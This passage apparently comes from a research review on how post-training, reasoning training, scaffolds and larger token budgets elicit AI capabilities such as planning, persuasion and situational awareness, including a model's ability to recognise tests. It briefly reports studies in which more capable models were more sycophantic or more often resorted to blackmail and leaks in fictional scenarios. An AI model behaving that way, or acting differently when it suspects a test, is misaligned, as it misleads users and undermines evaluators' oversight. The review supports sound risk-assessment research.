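In a fourth combination, a model solves whole problems but fails the separate steps. This suggests that the tester has divided the task wrongly or that the model is using a shortcut.

Qu tested the scheme with the two operations on strings of digits described earlier. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Three small models received different preparation and then identical reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 on problems that combine F and G, before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

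| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

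Full-solution support predicted the outcome well. Models improved if they started with even a few successes and otherwise stayed at zero. Gemma, in the fourth row, fits this pattern despite looking like an exception, because it had solved a few of the training problems before reinforcement learning began.

Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. The models in the third row scored 1% or less on G alone, yet they used G correctly inside complete solutions and improved through reinforcement learning. Testing a step in isolation can evidently miss an ability the model has in context. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

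### What follows for the order of abilities

These experiments make it likely that one base model can yield different sequences of abilities. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the same starting model learned to combine functions only when its training rewarded combinations. Zhang and colleagues changed how far a model's abilities extended just by changing the difficulty of its practice problems. Early choices also affect later ones, because each gain brings new problems within reach. But nobody in these studies ran the decisive test of bringing out the same two abilities in opposite orders from the same base model.

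The order is probably not completely free either, because some abilities depend on others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models learning Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between short branches before those that needed one long chain. A developer working with Zhang and colleagues' models could probably bring out long zoo problems before long school problems, or the reverse, as long as pretraining had included some of both. But it is hard to see how any training would produce reliable 20-operation solutions before 12-operation ones.

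Applying this to situational awareness, planning and persuasion goes far beyond the evidence. Nearly all of these studies use mathematics, code or artificial tasks, and none tests situational awareness or persuasion. Tang and colleagues list "context anxiety" among the behaviours that their model developed without being taught. The term usually means that a model acts as if worried about running out of room to write, which suggests some attention to its own limits, but they didn't measure the model's situational awareness.

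The most relevant result may be a test of transfer by Yuan and colleagues. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. A model with the same basics solved 35% after reinforcement learning on combining string functions, with no further practice at Countdown. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely. If this holds more widely, learning to combine skills in one field could release abilities in several others at once, wherever the model already has the component skills. A base model trained on text about AI evaluations and how developers train models has many of the components needed to recognise a test. It is less clear that it has those needed for persuasion, such as anticipating how a particular listener will react.

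Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the scores of Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model essentially unchanged on six other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. A model that small may have few component skills to combine outside mathematics, or the benchmarks may have required little combining.

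## Whether one general factor lies behind model capabilities

Bansal and colleagues' small model gained little outside mathematics, but across many models, those that do well at mathematics usually do well at coding, science questions and most other tests too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, explained it. If language models have such a general factor, and post-training raises it, situational awareness, planning and persuasion should improve together.

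### Extracting a factor from a table of scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zⱼ(m) measures how far model m stands above or below the average on benchmark j. Then they give each of the K benchmarks a weight v and add up:

g(m) = v₁z₁(m) + v₂z₂(m) + … + v_K z_K(m).

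Principal component analysis finds the weights that maximise the variance of g across models, subject to their squares summing to 1. This g is the first principal component. The weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix R = ZᵀZ/(N − 1), where Z is the standardised table and N is the number of models. The matching eigenvalue, λ₁, is the variance of g, and λ₁/K is the share of the table's total variance that a single number per model can account for.

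This share is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, it would be

λ₁/K = [1 + (K − 1)r]/K.

The first component would explain 20% of the variance in scores if five benchmarks were unrelated, and 77% if every pair correlated at 0.71. To check that a component didn't arise by chance, researchers shuffle each column of scores separately, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. They usually keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled tables. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which accounts for measurement error in each benchmark separately, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

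### How much one factor explains

In an early study, described by Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard of open models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Kearns used a later version of the same leaderboard, with scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to analyse widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for well-known models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview.

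| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |

The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores, so models look more one-dimensional than people. But the figure for models depends heavily on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a broader mix of tests, including office work, computer use and video, and there the first component explains only about half the variance.

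A broad factor can also miss an ability that the benchmarks used to derive it don't test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on visual pattern puzzles alone correlated at only 0.09.

### The factor before and after reasoning models

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, when laboratories competed mainly by building larger models, one component explained 92% of the variance. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the following six months and to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation.

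The 64% is based on four models, which is far too few. About 5% of Krakauer's shuffled tables of seven models had a first component larger than 64%, and the share would be higher with four models. Krakauer couldn't run the shuffling test on the last group, and no second factor passed it in the other groups.

The earlier part of the decline has more support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. But the first period lasted about 13 months and the second six, so the first group includes more of the general progress that raises all scores together. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and models become harder to tell apart as they approach a test's maximum score. Either effect would lower the share even if models had not specialised. When Krakauer pooled all the models on the four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90% throughout.

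Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation in what remains of the scores after removing the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. Most of this negative correlation follows from the calculation itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and five such remainders must have an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53) are more informative.

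### Why benchmark scores rise together

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between the 19 tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and scores follow an S-shaped curve. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The curve accounts for most of this change, however, because leaving size out gave almost the same three factors.

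Differences in release date also strengthen the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any test. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share of variance explained by one factor on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, which is still well above chance.

These influences matter here because post-training does not change a model's parameter count. If large models beat small ones at everything, a developer can use that pattern to predict the results of a larger pretraining run, but it is little help in predicting what reasoning training will do to a given base model.

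The part of the factor that remains after these corrections has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI describes as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A jump from one new method would release several capabilities in the deep world but, in the contingent one, only those that the developer had worked on.

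### Developers' profiles

Small, persistent differences between developers are some evidence for the contingent world. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which barely stood out from noise, gave positive weight to agent tasks and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

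Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same tendency using a separate index for each subject. Most generations of Claude did better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would predict. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores. This suggests that the gap reflected Anthropic's priorities more than a fixed limit.

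By September 2026 the two leading laboratories' models still had different strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software. Astra scored six points higher on mathematics than on software, three times its overall lead over Fable. These scores compare finished products, so they can't separate the effects of post-training from those of different base models.

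### Tests that bear on safety

Neither Krakauer's five benchmarks nor Kearns's 19 tests include situational awareness or persuasion. Epoch AI's collection comes closer to testing planning, because it includes simulated office work and a game about building factories.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety tests with a general capability score for 26 chat models. The score came from 12 benchmarks, and the first component explained 71% of the variance among the models. On the safety tests, a higher score meant a safer model. Capability correlated at 0.82 with recognising everyday moral norms, at 0.81 with avoiding common misconceptions, and at −0.67 with the test for sycophancy, which is repeating the answer a user prefers. The more capable chat models therefore tended to be more sycophantic.

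Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish moral knowledge, which correlates with capability, from propensities, which may not. If the distinction holds more widely, scores on a quiz about how language models are trained would probably correlate with the general factor, while a model's tendency to act differently when it suspects a test might not. Persuasion could divide similarly into how well a model argues when asked to and how readily it tries to change someone's mind.

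More recent evidence on agents is also mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests into one score. The score correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks among 20 models. In a group of 21, it correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so models that knew more tended to behave worse. That correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40. The study found no general safety factor, and some models with similar knowledge scores behaved very differently depending on who had developed them.

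Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. In their first seven models, resisting harmful requests and correctly recognising harmless behaviour had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

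### Correlated levels and correlated gains

All of these correlations compare performance levels across different models, but joint release concerns gains, meaning how much one base model improves after post-training. Levels can correlate almost perfectly even when gains don't correlate at all.

Suppose a laboratory builds a better base model each year and post-trains each one. The table shows invented scores before and after, with the gain in brackets.

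| Base model | Situational awareness | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 → 22 (+12) | 5 → 7 (+2) | 15 → 17 (+2) |
| 2024 | 30 → 32 (+2) | 25 → 37 (+12) | 35 → 37 (+2) |
| 2025 | 50 → 52 (+2) | 45 → 47 (+2) | 55 → 67 (+12) |
| 2026 | 70 → 82 (+12) | 65 → 77 (+12) | 75 → 87 (+12) |

The final scores for any two abilities correlate at 0.96 or 0.97, and one component explains 98% of their variance. But the gains from post-training for any two abilities have a correlation of exactly zero, and their first component explains only a third of the variance, the lowest possible share for three abilities. Post-training mainly released situational awareness in 2023, planning in 2024 and persuasion in 2025. An analyst who saw only the final scores would find a strong general factor and might wrongly expect each round of post-training to raise all three abilities at once.

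The same problem affects comparisons between base models and their trained versions. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that the performance of instruction-tuned models correlates closely with that of their base models. In the invented table, scores before and after training also correlate at 0.97 or more for each ability, although the gains are unrelated.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They report that these related differently to model size and to instruction tuning, and conclude that a change to a model might improve one ability and impair another. According to Kearns, their sample had only 29 models, all released before reasoning models existed.

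### Measuring gains directly

A fair test would measure situational awareness, planning and persuasion in many base models before and after the same post-training, then correlate the gains across models. A positive correlation would mean that models that gained a lot in one ability tended to gain a lot in the others.

The test needs the average gain for each ability, in a common unit such as compute-equivalent gain, as well as the correlation between gains, because correlation doesn't measure their size. If planning always gained ten times as much as persuasion, their gains would correlate perfectly while the gap between them grew. If training added exactly ten points to every ability in every model, the abilities would all rise together, but the correlation would be undefined because the gains wouldn't vary.

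In Duan's comparison of post-training runs, one of the two base models often failed to finish with an answer in the required format, and training corrected this. Duan therefore excluded problems where more than a quarter of the base model's attempts lacked a final answer. In a test across several abilities, fixing the format alone could raise every score at once and look like the release of several latent capabilities.

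Noise causes the opposite error. A gain is the difference between two imperfect measurements, so even abilities that truly improve together will show less than perfect correlation. Duan estimates the limit by splitting the runs into halves and correlating their average gains. If the halves agree at r, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

R = 2r/(1 + r),

and no predictor should be expected to correlate with that average above √R. With r = 0.68, the ceiling is 0.90. For the gains of two abilities, the corresponding ceiling is √(R₁R₂). A correlation of 0.4 between planning gains and persuasion gains would be strong evidence of joint release if the ceiling were 0.45, and much weaker evidence if it were 0.9.

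Gains can also look alike because they are measured from the same starting score. If a base model happens to do badly on a test, every later version will appear to have improved on that test. When Duan measured the starting score separately for the two halves, the ceilings fell from about 0.9 to 0.80 for one base model and 0.84 for the other.

Even within mathematics, the signals available before training captured over half of the predictable variation in final accuracy but less than a third of the predictable variation in gains. Extending the test to persuasion would be expensive because each base model would need two trials with human participants. The test would also need many more than seven base models, because Wang and colleagues' random groups of seven often produced strong correlations by chance.

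## How unequal the gains are across tasks

Researchers have estimated compute-equivalent gains for many tasks, and the estimates run from 1 (no gain) to more than 2,000, though the largest come from crude methods. If the gains for situational awareness, planning and persuasion differed by anywhere near that much, elicitation could easily reorder these capabilities.

### From test scores to a gain

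The best method starts with several models from one family that differ in pretraining compute and lack the enhancement. Their scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off near the maximum. The simplest such curve is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b log₁₀ C,

where p is the share of questions a model gets right and C is its pretraining compute. The researcher picks a and b to fit the scores, puts the enhanced model's score into the equation, and solves for C′, the compute at which an unenhanced model would match it. Dividing by the compute that the enhanced model actually used gives

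C′/C = 10^(Δ/b),

where Δ is the amount by which the enhancement raises ln[p/(1 − p)].

Suppose an enhancement raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, so that Δ, the rise in the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)], is about 1. If tenfold more pretraining would raise the log-odds on this test by the same amount, the gain is 10. The same rise in score would be a gain of 100 on a test where tenfold more pretraining raises the log-odds by 0.5, and a gain of about 3 where it raises them by 2.

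A large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or, as Davidson and colleagues point out, that extra pretraining does very little. This isn't really a flaw for predicting when capabilities will arrive, because if pretraining hardly improves a capability, even a modest gain from elicitation can bring it forward by years.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and seldom had enough models to fit a curve, so they could often only set a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 20. In other cases they drew a straight line through two points. One method of checking mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 points, and a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher,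 so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

### Gains before reasoning models

These are some of their estimates from 2023. The last column compares the cost of running the model with and without the enhancement.

| Type | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | 10× |
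| Scaffold | LATS, an agent that tries actions and searches through the results | Above 10 on a coding test | About 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 | Above 26 on a mathematics test | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in general science; above 67 in mathematics | 1× |
| Data and choosing among solutions | The same, with a majority vote | Above 6 in general science; above 2,000 in mathematics | Above 16× and 64× |

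The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that one method can help some subjects far more than others. One of the two "general science" tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. The two groups differ mostly in difficulty, and Davidson and colleagues also used a smaller model as the baseline for the harder tests. The figure of 2,000 comes from extending a straight line well beyond the data, and the same line gives a gain of 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. The bound of 67 is much safer because an actual model with 67 times the compute scored lower.

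Smaller differences within a single method are more convincing. Letting a model look up similar passages while it predicted text gave a gain of about 43 on Wikipedia articles, 8 to 17 on general web text, and almost nothing on two other datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting gave more than 67 on one puzzle about joining letters, about 9 on school mathematics, and less on several other tests. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated the estimate with newer models and different datasets.

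They gave no figure for many scaffolds because the formula can't be calculated when no amount of pretraining would match the enhanced system. A language model can't run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft without a scaffold, however much text it has read.

### What reasoning training added

In 2025 Epoch AI applied the curve method to the first reasoning models, fitting a curve to OpenAI's GPT series and treating o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training added. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, o1's score implied a gain of about 9, although reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their predecessors. Epoch AI did the same for Anthropic by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Across both companies and three science and mathematics tests, the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate near 10.

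Some of that range reflects real differences between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA. But OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. Because the order of gains varied by developer even between two mathematics tests, we can't be confident about the order for planning and persuasion.

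Reasoning models showed no gain over their ordinary counterparts on about a tenth of benchmarks, but on most of the others they scored more than 5 points higher. The weak spots included a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which models guess where someone took a photograph. Creative writing is hard to check and GeoBench relies on images, which may roughly explain these results. But reasoning models did better on another image test, and o1 beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers.

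Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could also separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would come from multiplying roughly threefold gains from each. The training share probably includes the effect of some extra computation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

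Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, some may have been trained on the test questions, and the pairings were guesses, though SemiAnalysis' account of OpenAI's models supports the one between o1 and GPT-4o. The method may also understate the gain. Newer models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so a curve that attributes all their improvement to compute underestimates how much more compute it would take to match the reasoning model.

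In April 2026, Epoch AI analyzed progress over time instead. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve, fitted to early data, predicted the following six months. The measures were its general capability index, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Progress sped up with reasoning models on every measure except the WeirdML index.

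For the three that sped up, two separate straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rates are uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no break when reasoning models appeared.

The faster trend affects the gaps between capabilities more than the initial jump does. Suppose two capabilities are each two years away at the old pace. If progress on only one becomes 2.5 times as fast, it arrives in under ten months, about 14 months before the other.

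### Larger budgets at answer time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much models gain from larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets they say are 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults.

In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, worked on five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold. When a model's working memory filled up, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that the system had saved the answer. Each model attempted each task five separate times in each condition,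 and an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above what published evaluations typically allow, followed by the variation between models. Where published budgets vary, the table measures the gain from the largest. The last column, calculated from the others, converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

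| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
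| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Raw gains are much smaller on software tasks than in mathematics, but for TerminalBench this may be because the study added little to typical budgets, which were already large (last column). HealthBench, by contrast, barely improved with a budget over 600 times larger. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 of its problems, so one extra solution adds more than 8 points.

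McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed earlier AISI data on cyberattacks, in which ten models attempted 71 hacking puzzles with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving when the tokens ran out. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Newer models usually get more out of a large budget. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tasks each generation could solve in at least two runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, and on three of them the increase was clearly concentrated among the harder tasks. They also solved their solvable tasks more often on every benchmark except HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent, and were negligible on FrontierMath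 and Humanity's Last Exam.

With extra tokens, newer models mainly gain the ability to finish hard tasks on which older models would stay stuck, rather than doing the same work faster. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept going. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget among ten shorter runs, probably because they have become better at noticing a mistake and changing course within one long run, so they have less need to start again. Their reliance on catching mistakes would also explain why extra tokens barely improve HealthBench scores, since a model has little way of checking its medical advice while it works. On that benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

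Feedback and lenient scoring make these results generous to the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Even the lower figure counts a run as successful if the model gave a correct answer and then a wrong one. But the results are conservative in another way, because the study used one plain scaffold and didn't tailor it to each benchmark.

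### What scaffolds add on their own

How much a better scaffold would have helped is disputed. The 2026 measurements range from almost nothing to 28 percentage points.

At the low end, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line, and the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds.

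Those small numbers partly reflect how close the models already were to a perfect score. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, while Inkling failed 15.9% and 8.4%. In both cases the better scaffold removed over 40% of the failures. On harder tasks, where models fail more often, the same proportional reduction could raise scores by many more percentage points.

Elaborate commercial scaffolds don't reliably beat simple ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and found no significant difference for either company's model. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower in their developers' scaffolds than in a minimal one. On investment banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had a modest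 effect on quality and a large effect on running time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold between scaffolds, while success rates differed by no more than 8 points.

Other comparisons found much larger effects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), although Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports a 20.5% improvement for the same model in Anthropic's own software, but a 12.8% drop for Kimi K2 Thinking when it moved to OpenAI's. Its results suggest that a scaffold that suits one model can hamper another, though it used only ten scenarios.

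The 28-point figure comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), in which Starace tested five models on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, after registering predictions in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder tasks in a simple loop of thinking and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that assigned planning, acting and reviewing to separate copies of the model. The comparison excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves the difference.

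The comparison also changes more than the scaffold's structure, because the simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor. Two of Starace's scaffolds had the same tools as each other and gave Opus nearly the same advantage over the simple loop, so tools may account for much of the 28 points. Starace also switched off reasoning in every model. A scaffold that makes a model plan first and review its work afterwards may provide what reasoning training would have provided. If so, the two gains overlap, and multiplying them would overstate their combined effect.

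Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus. The Opus range combines results from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Starace predicted that stronger models would gain less, but found this only on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most.

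These comparisons probably don't measure the largest effect of scaffolds, because every system in them already had a working loop and some tools. Going from no scaffold to any decent one made a whole class of tasks possible, in planning, web research and software work together. This supports the idea that scaffolding releases several capabilities at once, but developers have already made most of that gain. Swapping one good scaffold for another now changes the score by a few points in most tests, though it can still matter a lot for a model poorly matched to its scaffold.

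### What the numbers do to the gaps

In the earlier arithmetic, the ratio between two gains multiplies the gap between two capabilities. Epoch AI found a fourfold difference between the gains on the mock AIME and GPQA, which would move two capabilities apart, or together, by one year if compute grows fourfold a year. If one capability gained tenfold from reasoning training and another gained nothing, they would shift by about 20 months relative to each other. The full range of gains, from 1 to 100, amounts to 3.3 years, and part of it is measurement error. Differences of this size can easily change the order of capabilities that were already close, but they are far smaller than the factor of 2,000 in the older estimates.

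The effect of larger budgets grows with each generation of models, whereas the earlier arithmetic treated each gain as a fixed number. If the gain on long, checkable tasks keeps rising while the gain on tasks like HealthBench stays near 1, the gap between the two gains will widen with every new model, even if nobody invents a new method.

Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Epoch AI estimated a gain for situational awareness or persuasion. Planning is measured only by proxies, such as METR's time horizon and AISI's simulated network attack, which gives credit for 32 steps. Nobody has converted results on these proxies into equivalent amounts of pretraining compute. For agent tasks the conversion may be impossible, because a base model without a scaffold scores zero at every size.

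Elicitation may not always raise situational awareness. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished a task by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist, and METR took this as a sign that the model hadn't realised it was in an automated test. Codex is mostly a tool for people who check in as the agent works, so the scaffold may have made the mistake more likely. If so, it lowered situational awareness, which would be a gain below 1.

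Eli and Joel, writing for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, argue that researchers should measure enhancements directly on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities instead of using the gain on an average task. For persuasion, the curve method would take at least five trials with human participants. Four would test models of different sizes without reasoning training, to fit the curve, and one would test a model with reasoning training. Testing whether the gain changes with size would take eight trials.

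## What moved together from instruction tuning to reasoning models

Developers have seen several elicitation jumps, starting with instruction tuning in 2022. If such jumps tend to release situational awareness, planning and persuasion together, test results from before and after them should show it. Several planning studies come close to comparing two versions of the same base model, but very few studies of situational awareness do, and the standard tests don't measure persuasion.

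### Instruction tuning

OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022 by training GPT-3 in two steps. Instruction training used about 13,000 examples, and preference training used reinforcement learning against a reward model built from people's ratings. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the two steps together took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

Instruction following improved most, with a gain above 3,900, the product of two lower bounds. In human ratings, fine-tuning improved on a prompted GPT-3 by more than making the model 30 times larger would have, and reinforcement learning added the equivalent of more than another 130-fold increase in size. A footnote to the estimate uses 4 instead of 30, which would lower the total to 520. Both totals favor the resulting model, InstructGPT, because its reinforcement learning optimized for raters' approval.

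On three other tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so post-training helped more than a 130-fold increase in parameters. Many other language tests showed little or no improvement. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, also saw some scores fall, including those for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, but mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss.

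A very large gain in one skill therefore came with no gain in many others. The InstructGPT tests didn't cover planning, situational awareness or persuasion. Rater preference doesn't measure persuasion, because raters can prefer an answer without changing their minds.

Two years later, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence on situational awareness with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of it. Some questions check whether a model answers as if it were human, such as whether it needs three meals a day. Others ask it to pick out its own writing, or to judge whether a passage comes from a test or from real use. Chat models outscored their base models on this dataset, but not on tests of general knowledge. Instruction and preference training thus seems to have raised situational awareness selectively, perhaps because it teaches a model to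 answer as an AI assistant.

Some situational awareness also appeared before much ability to plan. In early 2024, during a retrieval test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, an ordinary chat model, output a comment that someone might have planted an odd sentence as a joke or to check its attention. The same model solved at most 1.3% of a set of disguised planning puzzles. The comment is only an anecdote, but it came six months before the first reasoning model.

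### Planning before and after reasoning training

Those puzzles come from PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, so the model can't rely on familiar descriptions.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better on both versions than any earlier model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave it 600 small problems of each kind. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, while GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. No earlier model scored above 62.6% on the ordinary problems or reached 5% on the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues presumed, as Epoch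 AI later did, that OpenAI had built o1-preview on GPT-4o.

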